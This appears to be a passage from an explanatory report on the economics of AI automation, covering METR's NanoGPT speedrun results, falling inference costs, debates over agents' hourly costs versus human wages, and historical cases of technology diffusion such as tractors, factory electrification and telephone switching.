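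The improvements that people and agents have found in the speedrun fit this description fairly well. In 2024 human contestants invented Muon, a new method of adjusting a model during training, which made the record 21% faster and which developers have since used to train much larger models. Two of the improvements made with AI systems were gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%, and came from standard programming techniques. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a similar training program. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped, for a total improvement of 11%. Karpathy considered the changes real, and had missed them himself, but didn't think they were groundbreaking research. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents working alone that spring could do work that would take a professional between a week and a month. METR's later experiment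 suggests a lower figure, at least for this problem, since a person would have needed about 24 hours to match Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement.

The metaphor is weaker where one discovery makes others possible, which the model deliberately leaves out. In October 2026, Brunborg reduced the NanoGPT record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by letting the language model look up hints based on short sequences of text (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1% improvement, reaching 6.7 seconds in steps of 1% would have cost about $440,000, far more than all the human work on the first 82 records. An idea like this can also expose many new low apples, because agents can now tune a method that didn't exist before. Brunborg's result shows that METR's rate describes an ordinary stretch of the competition and may badly underestimate what human research can achieve on a large budget.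 METR says the expenditure horizon works best where progress is smooth.

Agents' limits also don't stay fixed for long. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the easiest problems posed by Paul Erdős and that some six hundred remained. Tao thought that "a few more will be breached" after the next big advance in the models. That October, OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems, which fits the prediction of a sudden jump with each new model, but the jump was much bigger than Tao's words suggest. The Millennium Prize problem that was solved is also hard to describe as easy.

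### Newer models and people who work with AI

METR's six runs are already out of date. They did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted soon after the experiment. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three in 153 runs on a related competition that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

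Some of this difference is due to budgets, as Fable 5 worked for almost nine days, Opus 4.8 for three and GPT-5.5 for about one. But Fable 5 was also well ahead after 24 hours, when it had closed 41% of the gap, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. It doubled its gain over the following week, whereas METR's results for older models might lead one to expect little progress after the first day. Prime Intellect gives no costs in dollars, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from these runs. The agents were also catching up with a human record, which is easier than improving on it, and they may already have known some of the improvements that led to it. METR had to discard its own first set of runs, which started from a 2024 record, because the models remembered improvements that people had made since then.

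METR still uses a more constrained form of the competition, which was one of five tasks on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong performance on it was a main reason METR (2026) judged that model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified results. The horizons of $0 to $3,300 therefore probably understate what agents can do alone by late 2026, by an unknown amount. They also come from a single problem with a clear numerical goal, whereas much research has neither a single goal nor an easy way to measure progress.

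A bigger limitation of the experiment is that the agents worked alone, while most companies have people and AI work together. A person who uses AI well should do at least as well as either would alone, since they can always choose not to use it. But people don't always choose well, and METR points to one of its earlier studies, in which people did worse with AI than without it. To compare the curve for people working with AI to the curves for people and AI alone, researchers would have to give similar people the same task with and without AI, which is difficult to organise.

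METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a more practical method. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a language model, and METR randomly assigned each one Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone had an AI, the pilot measures the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the gain over working without AI. It also counts only hours of human work, so a company would have to add the price of each model to know which combination of person and model was cheaper.

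## How long after AI can do a task does it become affordable?

In the bookkeeping example, AI could close a month's accounts for $4,000 in year 1 and matched the bookkeeper's price of $400 in year 3. The length of this wait for a real task depends on how much the AI costs compared with a person when it can first do the task, and on how fast that cost then falls. If the cost ratio starts at R and the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of d each year, cost parity arrives after

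ln R / ln d

years, as long as wages don't change. The table gives the wait in months.

| Cost ratio when AI can first do the task | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 5-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 | 24 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 52 | 36 | 32 |

If the ratio is already below 1 when AI can first do the task, there is no wait. Recent estimates of d agree fairly well, but estimates of R for the same AI agents differ by a factor of ten or more.

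### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI measures d by tracking the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which is 725 times cheaper.

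The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter when the score has just become possible and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the 66% rate lasted, an AI that cost ten times as much as a person would reach cost parity in a little over six months.

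Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They counted the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each model used on a benchmark and multiplied that count by the lowest price any provider charged. Their central estimates were 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold for competition mathematics and 4.7-fold for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The SWE-bench estimate is the closest to paid work but also the least certain, since it comes from 13 data points and has a 90% confidence interval that runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a slight rise.

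An older estimate by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it compared prices per token. A model that costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens is five times as expensive to use. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, made this a serious problem for per-token comparisons.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in the cost of the same performance to better algorithms, and most of the rest of the fall to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes technical changes such as training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, called distillation, and teaching models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2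 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

These rates probably overstate how quickly real work gets cheaper. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and Epoch AI considers heavily distilled ones more brittle. Models below some minimum size may also be unable to work well as general-purpose agents. Both sets of headline figures are based on the cheapest models at each level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the annual fall for GPQA Diamond shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold, and for all models that anyone can download and run, it was 1.2-fold.

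Someone who doesn't switch to the cheapest model may therefore see little change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. Such results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks that the models might have seen in training, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated price trend changed a lot.

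### The price of the best performance

New records often get more expensive even as the cost of matching old scores falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. When they held spending fixed, performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, while the rate of improvement on the other two benchmarks changed much less.

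The best result can cost much more than one that is only slightly worse. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares agents on long AI research and development tasks, using the best of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, and cost an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 and cost $16.50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower than both and cost $4.30.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 set the most famous of the expensive AI records by scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5, so o3 cost roughly 600 times as much.

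A year later, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task. It called this a 390-fold improvement because by then it estimated that o3 had cost $4,500 per task. Starting from $3,000, the fall was about 260-fold. With either starting figure, the cost ratio dropped from several hundred to about 2 in twelve months. At 10-fold a year, the same fall would have taken about two and a half years. But developers had a strong incentive to improve on such a well-known test, so tasks that nobody uses as a benchmark may get cheaper more slowly.

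### Are agents getting more expensive by the hour?

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take people minutes. For longer work, the main evidence on R comes from METR's software tasks, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what an AI agent costs per hour of human work. He divided the cost of completing a task as long as the agent's 50% time horizon by the length of that task. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $20 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10. Time horizons had been growing exponentially. If the cost per task had grown at the same rate, the hourly cost would be unchanged, but if it had grown faster, the best agents were becoming less competitive with people.

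METR couldn't simply give Ord the costs of its tests, because it wants to find the best performance a model can reach and so lets agents keep spending until their results stop improving, sometimes long after. Ord instead used a chart METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each agent's time horizon against its budget per task. The line for people is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour, while the agents' lines rise steeply at first and then flatten.

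For each agent, Ord found the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond that point, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget, so each additional hour costs more.

| Agent | Cost per human hour at a cheaper point | Cost per human hour near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

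At its full horizon, o3 seemed to cost almost three times as much as a person and still failed half the time. Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would partly reflect what is possible with heavy spending, and practical use would fall further behind it over time.

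### What the successful runs cost

METR's records of individual runs lead to a very different estimate. They include the number of tokens an agent used on each task. A 2026 analysis multiplied that number by the model's price per token, then divided the result by the cost of having a person do the task. For successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the median was around 3% of the human cost, or $3.60 for work that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. The percentage didn't rise from one leading model to the next, even as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

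The analysis also calculated how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend much. An affordable horizon is the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending limit. The strictest limit was one thirty-second of the human cost, or $3.75 for a one-hour task. After 2024, affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, and the rate was almost the same with the strictest limit as with no limit. A strict limit ruled out some expensive models, but enough cheap ones remained to keep the trend going.

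Both estimates start from METR's tests, and most of the difference between them arises because Ord uses a budget while the later analysis uses actual spending. METR's chart shows the most that an agent may spend on any one task. With a $10 limit, METR counts a run as a failure if it reaches $10 without finishing, but a typical successful run costs far less. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while the chart shows a horizon of one to two hours only for limits above $10.

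The spending limit has to be so high because METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks raise the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent spends $4 for each hour that a task takes a person, and its horizon is 1.5 hours only if METR counts a few successes on six-hour tasks. Those successes cost $24 each, so the limit must be at least $24. Dividing $24 by 1.5 hours gives $16 an hour, four times what the agent spends. In METR's data, a budget-based calculation like Ord's gave between 9 and 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could create or hide a trend when only a handful are compared.

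The prices of OpenAI's models add to the difference. When METR drew the chart, it estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked surprisingly expensive, suspected that their true costs were several times lower, and warned readers not to rely on the comparison with human wages. But the upward trend he reported depends largely on o3 and GPT-5.

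The 3% figure is biased in the other direction because it leaves out failures. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, each success costs 6% of what a person charges. Including failed runs noticeably raised the median costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, though it didn't produce an upward trend across models. Agents also probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for them, and nobody knows what it would have cost to complete the tasks they failed. Results at the 80% horizon make this less worrying, since agents complete most tasks of that length and still cost much less than people.

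The run data are more useful to an employer who wants to know how much it will cost to have AI do work it can do. Ord's figures are closer to the cost of pushing a model to the limit of its abilities, which can be very high, as METR's NanoGPT experiment later confirmed.

Neither estimate includes the cost of checking whether the AI succeeded. On GDPval, checking took an expert 27% as long as doing the work. Adding this to an inference cost of 3% brings the total to 30% of the human cost, excluding the cost of redoing failed work.

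### Longer tasks or more computing per task

AI companies' spending on inference per task has clearly risen, and the dispute about hourly costs is partly about what that rise means. Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two possible causes. AI may be doing bigger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or it may be using more computation on tasks of the same size.

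Suppose a person charges $120 for a one-hour task and an agent can do it for $4, or 3.3% of the person's price. If a better agent can do ten-hour tasks for $40 each, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but a person would charge $1,200, so the agent still costs 3.3% as much. Developers could repeat this kind of progress indefinitely without making AI uncompetitive. If the agent instead costs $40 because the one-hour task is harder, it costs 33% as much as a person, and another tenfold increase would make it more than three times as expensive. OpenAI's 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle are an extreme example of spending more on tasks that haven't become longer.

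Greenblatt suspected that progress during 2025 came mostly from agents doing bigger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. He made an exception for some results, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to the cost of human labor. The graphs in his post use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence about which kind of progress was more common, but the run data fit his suspicion well.

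Ord replied the same day, agreeing that some growth in inference spending is harmless and some is a problem, but he wasn't convinced that Greenblatt had drawn the line between them in the right place. In one respect, METR's curves supported Greenblatt's case even more strongly than he had assumed. Greenblatt expected that doubling the budget would at first roughly double the horizon, but Ord read some of the curves as growing with about the fifth power of the budget, so doubling the budget would make the horizon about 32 times as long.

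OpenAI's curves also support Ord because they cross, with o1 doing better than o3 or GPT-5 on small budgets. If better models simply did more for the same money, each new curve would lie above the old one at every budget. Ord pointed out that even then, a new model's sweet spot could have a higher hourly cost than its predecessor's.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best an agent can do on a given budget, because METR produced them by stopping agents early. An agent given a large budget may leave a vital part of the task until the end. GPT-5 did this, so it looks worse on small budgets than it would if METR had told it to economise. Ord accepted the point. To settle the matter, METR would have to rerun the same models with instructions and software designed for each budget.

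Even then, the results might not hold for less clearly specified work. An engineer spends much of a four-hour task finding out what the customer needs and which approaches won't work with the existing code. An agent without that knowledge may try many more wrong approaches, and their number can grow faster than the length of the task. In that case, the cost ratio would rise with task length on real projects even if it stays flat on tasks with complete instructions.

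### When AI needed a new system for every task

With earlier kinds of AI, running costs mattered much less than the cost of building the system. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, which can do tasks such as inspecting products for defects. They used a US government database of what workers do in each occupation to select the tasks that a vision system could take over. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated what a firm would pay to build and run one, and compared this with the wages it would save. They found that only 23% of the wages US firms paid for vision tasks were for work that would have been worth automating.

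One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking food quality, so a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. That is far less than the cost of collecting images of good and bad ingredients, training a model on them and maintaining it.

Running the finished system was cheap by comparison. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which uses a related cost model, deliberately overestimates the running cost by assuming that a worker can classify one image every second, so the machine has to process an enormous number of images to replace that worker. It still treats the running cost as relatively small.

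When fixed costs are high, whether automation saves money depends on scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the bakery's system cost $30,000 a year to build and maintain. The bakery would lose $16,000 a year by using the system alone, but if fifty bakeries shared it, each would pay $600 a year. Svanberg and colleagues expected computer vision to spread faster if specialist companies sold it as a service to many firms.

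General-purpose models come close to this arrangement. A bakery can now send a photograph to a model that already recognises mould, and the developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers. The bakery still has to install a camera, test whether the model is accurate enough and decide who throws away the bad flour. But it no longer needs machine-learning engineers, so the 23% figure is a poor guide to what general-purpose models make worthwhile. It is more relevant to tasks where a firm has to collect its own data or build special equipment. Firms also used to pay a large part of the cost before the system did any work, whereas now they pay it each time they use the model.

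### Why cheap work can lead to large bills

A cost ratio of 3% can be consistent with reports in 2026 of firms that spend more on AI than on salaries, because a firm's AI bill also depends on how much work the AI does. At 3%, a firm would spend as much on AI as on its staff only if the AI did about 33 times as much work as they do, measured by how long the work would take people.

That is a lot of work, but a firm's ratio can be much higher than 3%. Suppose the ratio starts at 3%, but half the attempts fail, the firm chooses a setting that uses five times as much computation, and a second agent that costs as much as the first reviews everything. These assumptions are invented but modest, and together they multiply the ratio by 2 × 5 × 2, to 60%. The AI bill would then match the payroll once the AI did 1.7 times as much useful work as the staff.

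The choice of model alone can raise the cost of the same work several-fold. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can control how long they work, reports that the same set of 666 runs cost about $3,000 at list prices with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra. A firm that uses the strongest model for everything pays this premium even on easy tasks.

Agents can also work all night. The agents in the main *AgentTime* experiment ran for about 1,700 hours at a list price of at most $43 an hour. Running one agent nonstop at that price would cost $7,200 a week, while an engineer at $120 an hour costs $4,800 for a 40-hour week. One busy agent per engineer could therefore make the AI bill larger than the payroll. The firm still comes out ahead if the agent works several times as fast as a person and most of its output is useful, because it gets several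 weeks of engineering for less than the price of two weeks. It loses money if the agent spends most of its time trying variations that nobody will use.

Some spending on agents adds almost nothing, even when each agent works properly. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models teams in which people supervise agents in eight roles. The team pays for most agents by output, so they cost less when there is nothing to do or when people are already supervising as much as they can. But agents in three of the roles, including those that review new features, each cost a fixed amount per week. Each extra agent in these roles adds the same amount to the bill, but the benefit it adds shrinks towards zero as the team adds more.

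The cost also depends on how a firm pays. Heavy users can get much more computation from an AI subscription than the same money would buy at list prices. In the *AgentTime* experiments, one week's use of a single subscription was worth about $1,200 at list prices. A firm's bill can therefore jump when its staff switch from subscriptions to paying per token, even if they do the same work with the same models.

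Falling prices don't necessarily reduce bills, because people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability fell about 30-fold in the year to August 2026, and predicts that total spending will rise. If the price falls 30-fold and use grows 100-fold, spending more than triples. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Much of the new use is work that no firm would have paid a person to do, such as reading every paper on a topic or checking every contract in an archive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring", even though the company has better access to cheap models than almost anyone.

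Firms that sell products built on AI also pay for the inference used to serve customers. A company with ten employees and a million users may easily spend more on inference than on wages. To estimate its cost ratio, a firm would have to exclude the cost of serving customers, count only the output it uses itself, and work out what people would have charged to produce that output.

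## How long did earlier technologies take to spread once they worked?

Earlier technologies took decades to get from the first working machine to general use, and people who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this history. A technology can spread slowly because it still costs most users more than the old method, or because people haven't switched even though it is already cheaper. A falling price ends the first kind of delay but not necessarily the second. At recent rates of price decline, an AI that costs ten times as much as a person would reach cost parity in about one to two years.

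The table dates three events for four technologies, as far as the historical record allows.

| Technology | First working version | Cheaper for a typical user | Half converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny, England | About 1764 | Early 1770s | No exact date, probably the 1780s |
| Spinning jenny, France | 1771 (imported) | Not by 1790 | Not by 1790 |
| Electric motors, US factories | 1883 | By 1891 for small users, later for large plants | About 1918 (half of power capacity) |
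| Automatic switching, AT&T | 1889 | About 1917 in large cities, later in small towns | About 1936 |
| Tractor, US farms | 1892 | Disputed, 1920s to 1940s | About 1950 |

The dates 1918 and 1936 are estimated by assuming steady progress between the nearest years with data. The middle column is the least certain because there was rarely one typical user.

### The spinning jenny in England and France

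James Hargreaves, a weaver in Lancashire, invented the jenny in the mid-1760s. It let one woman spin many threads at once. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, asks why English spinners bought it and French spinners didn't. He treats the purchase as an investment that each year saves the spinner

w × Y × D × (1 − 1/P) − m,

where w is her daily wage, Y is the number of days a year she spins, D is the fraction of a full day she works, P is how many times as much she spins per hour with the jenny, and m is the cost of maintenance.

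In Allen's central case, a spinner worked 40% of a full day on 250 days a year. The jenny tripled her output per hour, saving about 67 full days of work a year. At English wages, those days were worth 35 shillings. After 7 shillings for maintenance, she gained 28 shillings a year from a machine that cost 70 shillings and lasted ten years, a return of 38%. In France, the same days were worth 30 livres, maintenance cost 14 and the jenny cost 140. The gain of 16 livres a year barely repaid the price before the machine wore out, so the return was only 2.5%. Other investments at the time paid about 15%. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% for India, where the data are much weaker.

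The number of jennies in each country fits these returns. Britain reportedly had 20,070 by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state aid. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because an official had brought a jenny to France in 1771 and the government had promoted it.

Allen's result depends on his assumption that a spinner uses the jenny to make the same amount of yarn in less time. If she worked the same hours as before and sold three times as much yarn at the old price, she would earn an extra 90 livres a year, and even in France the jenny would pay for itself in under two years. The first few buyers could have done this if merchants gave them enough cotton to spin, but not everyone could have, because so much extra yarn would have lowered the price. Allen's calculation therefore explains why the jenny didn't become common in French cottages better than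 it explains why hardly anyone there tried it.

The comparison also shows that the date when a machine reaches cost parity depends on local wages. The jenny did the same work in both countries, but labour was much cheaper in France. Similarly, an AI agent that costs $15 an hour has passed cost parity with an engineer in California but not with someone who does the same work elsewhere for $10.

### Were farmers slow to buy tractors?

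John Froelich built a petrol-powered tractor in Iowa in 1892, but in 1920 American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 they had about three million. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought tractors much faster. Several economists concluded that farmers had waited too long. One study of the corn belt estimated that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one.

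Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the farmers were right to wait. The price comparison leaves out wages and the quality of the tractors, which more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 on their index. Horses required more labour than tractors, so they became expensive only when labour did. Farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

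To test this explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers rent the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, land and labour each year. Tractors spread about as slowly in the model as they really did, even though its farmers have enough credit, are well informed and aren't reluctant to give up horses. The model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages stay at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade if tractor quality does.

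This is good evidence that a machine's price alone can make sensible buyers look slow to adopt it, but it doesn't rule out other delays. Manuelli and Seshadri set some of the model's parameters to match the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. After 1940, farmers also kept their horses longer than the model predicts. And the model takes the slow improvement of tractors as given, although anyone forecasting their spread in 1910 would have had to predict that improvement too.

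### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used them to turn the same shafts. Some later divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts, an arrangement called *unit drive*.

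In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reports that by 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for factories that needed little power, while steam was still cheaper for large ones. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

Factories gained little from the power that electric motors saved. Driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of the cost of production, and probably nearer a twentieth. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel was at most about 3% of total costs, so this lowered them by less than 1%. Reorganising the factory was worth far more. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows beneath a shaft. Cranes could move freely overhead, and a breakdown stopped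 one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901 the Columbia professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

Most factories didn't see these gains until the 1920s. Architects and engineers had to work out the new design for many industries and places, and replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable, as the economist Paul David explained in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" (quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

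A factory owner could be right to keep using steam after electricity had become cheaper. Suppose a new electric factory makes a product for $90, of which $70 is running costs and $20 pays for the building and equipment. A new steam factory makes it for $95, of which $80 is running costs and $15 pays for the building and equipment. Anyone building a new factory should choose electricity. But someone who already owns a steam factory can't recover the $15, so they compare the $80 running cost of steam with the $90 full cost of electricity and keep the steam engine until it wears out. A machine can therefore be cheaper for new firms years before it is cheaper for established ones. Devine notes that electricity companies found it harder to sell power to manufacturers that already generated their own.

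Productivity figures fit David's account. Output per hour in US manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% between 1919 and 1929, when unit drive became the most common arrangement. Assembly lines spread in the same years, so electricity doesn't account for all of the gain. But the big gains came about forty years after the first factory motor, and at least ten years after electricity supplied a quarter of factory power. The number of motors would have been a poor measure of how far the more valuable change, the switch to unit drive, had spread.

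### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this automatically. He offered it to the Bell System, the group of telephone companies under AT&T, but Bell didn't reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Bell's managers valued the operators' flexibility and disliked making customers dial.

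AT&T did not close the last manual exchange in its network until 1978, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The company had seemed ideally placed to automate. It was rich, made its own equipment and knew the technology well, and by the 1920s more than half of its employees were operators.

For almost thirty years, AT&T had little reason to replace its operators with automatic switches. Its trials in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service, partly because operators and their switchboards had become so fast and accurate. Around 1917, the machines matched operators on speed and errors, and AT&T estimated that they might save money in large cities. The company recommended them there and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by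 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the remaining delay to the size of towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of manual switching grows in proportion to that number, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much by automating. The order in which cities converted fits this explanation well. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones. Much of the country therefore still had to wait long after 1917 for the machine to become cheaper.

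The other obstacle was that much else depended on the operators. They timed calls for billing and helped confused callers. Automatic switching required new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and AT&T had to teach its customers to dial. Callers were also used to asking for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers.

A simple model shows why this could stop a company from using a machine that was cheaper than its workers. The business consists of several activities, such as billing and customer service. Each involves a task of its own and a task they all share, which here is switching. The cost of each activity is

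- 1 − β if people do both tasks,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the shared task,
- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

Here α is what the company saves by automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of using methods that fit together. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, replacing only the operators raises the cost from 0.85 to 0.90, or 6%, even though the machine is cheaper than they are at switching. Automating everything lowers the cost from 0.85 to 0.65, or 24%, but the company first has to pay to change every activity, which may not be worth it in a small market.

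Cost parity on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will save money by automating it. In the model, partial automation never pays when β is greater than α/2, however cheap the machine is to install. If the bookkeeper's accounts also serve as the firm's reminder to chase late payers, the firm has to include the cost of replacing that reminder when it works out whether the AI is cheaper.

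Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly doesn't explain why it was slow, since regulation encouraged it to invest in equipment by letting it use the expense to justify higher prices. They also point out that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show how fast competing companies would have moved.

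### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes work that official statistics mostly fail to count as investment. When a technology with many uses arrives, firms spend time and money on new procedures, training and software. Official statistics understate productivity growth at first, because they count this effort as an input but don't count the assets it creates as output. They overstate growth later, when those assets help to produce more but are still left out of the measured inputs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the *productivity J-curve* in a 2021 paper.

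Suppose an accounting practice has ten bookkeepers who together bring in $1 million a year. For two years, two of them stop serving clients to rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. Annual revenue falls to $800,000 for the same hours of work, so measured productivity falls by 20%. But if the new procedures are worth the lost revenue, the practice has also produced $200,000 worth of them each year, so its true productivity hasn't changed.

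In the third year all ten serve clients again, and the new procedures help them bring in $1.1 million. Measured productivity is now 10% higher than at the start, but some of that gain is the return on the $400,000 the practice invested. If investments of this kind normally earn 15% a year, that return is $60,000, and the true improvement is only 4%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

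Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. They measured productivity as output relative to labour and capital combined. The adjustment can be large because firms may spend much more on changing how they work than on the machines themselves.

The J-curve makes weak productivity growth hard to interpret, because a technology in its investment phase can look the same in the statistics as one that will never be worth much. People can therefore use the J-curve to excuse a disappointing technology. To tell the two cases apart, an economist would need evidence that firms are making the hidden investments, such as staff time spent redesigning work, and that the firms that started earliest are already doing better.

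### What the average lags measure

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data from 166 countries to estimate how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, averaging more than a century for steam and motor ships but less than twenty years for personal computers and the internet.

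These figures measure when a technology reached a country, not when most people there were using it. The lags may also appear to shorten partly because the data end in the early 2000s. The data can include a country that took a century to adopt the steamship, but not yet one that would take fifty years to adopt the personal computer. Still, Comin and Hobijn found that lags shortened throughout the two centuries, so the recent technologies don't account for the whole trend.

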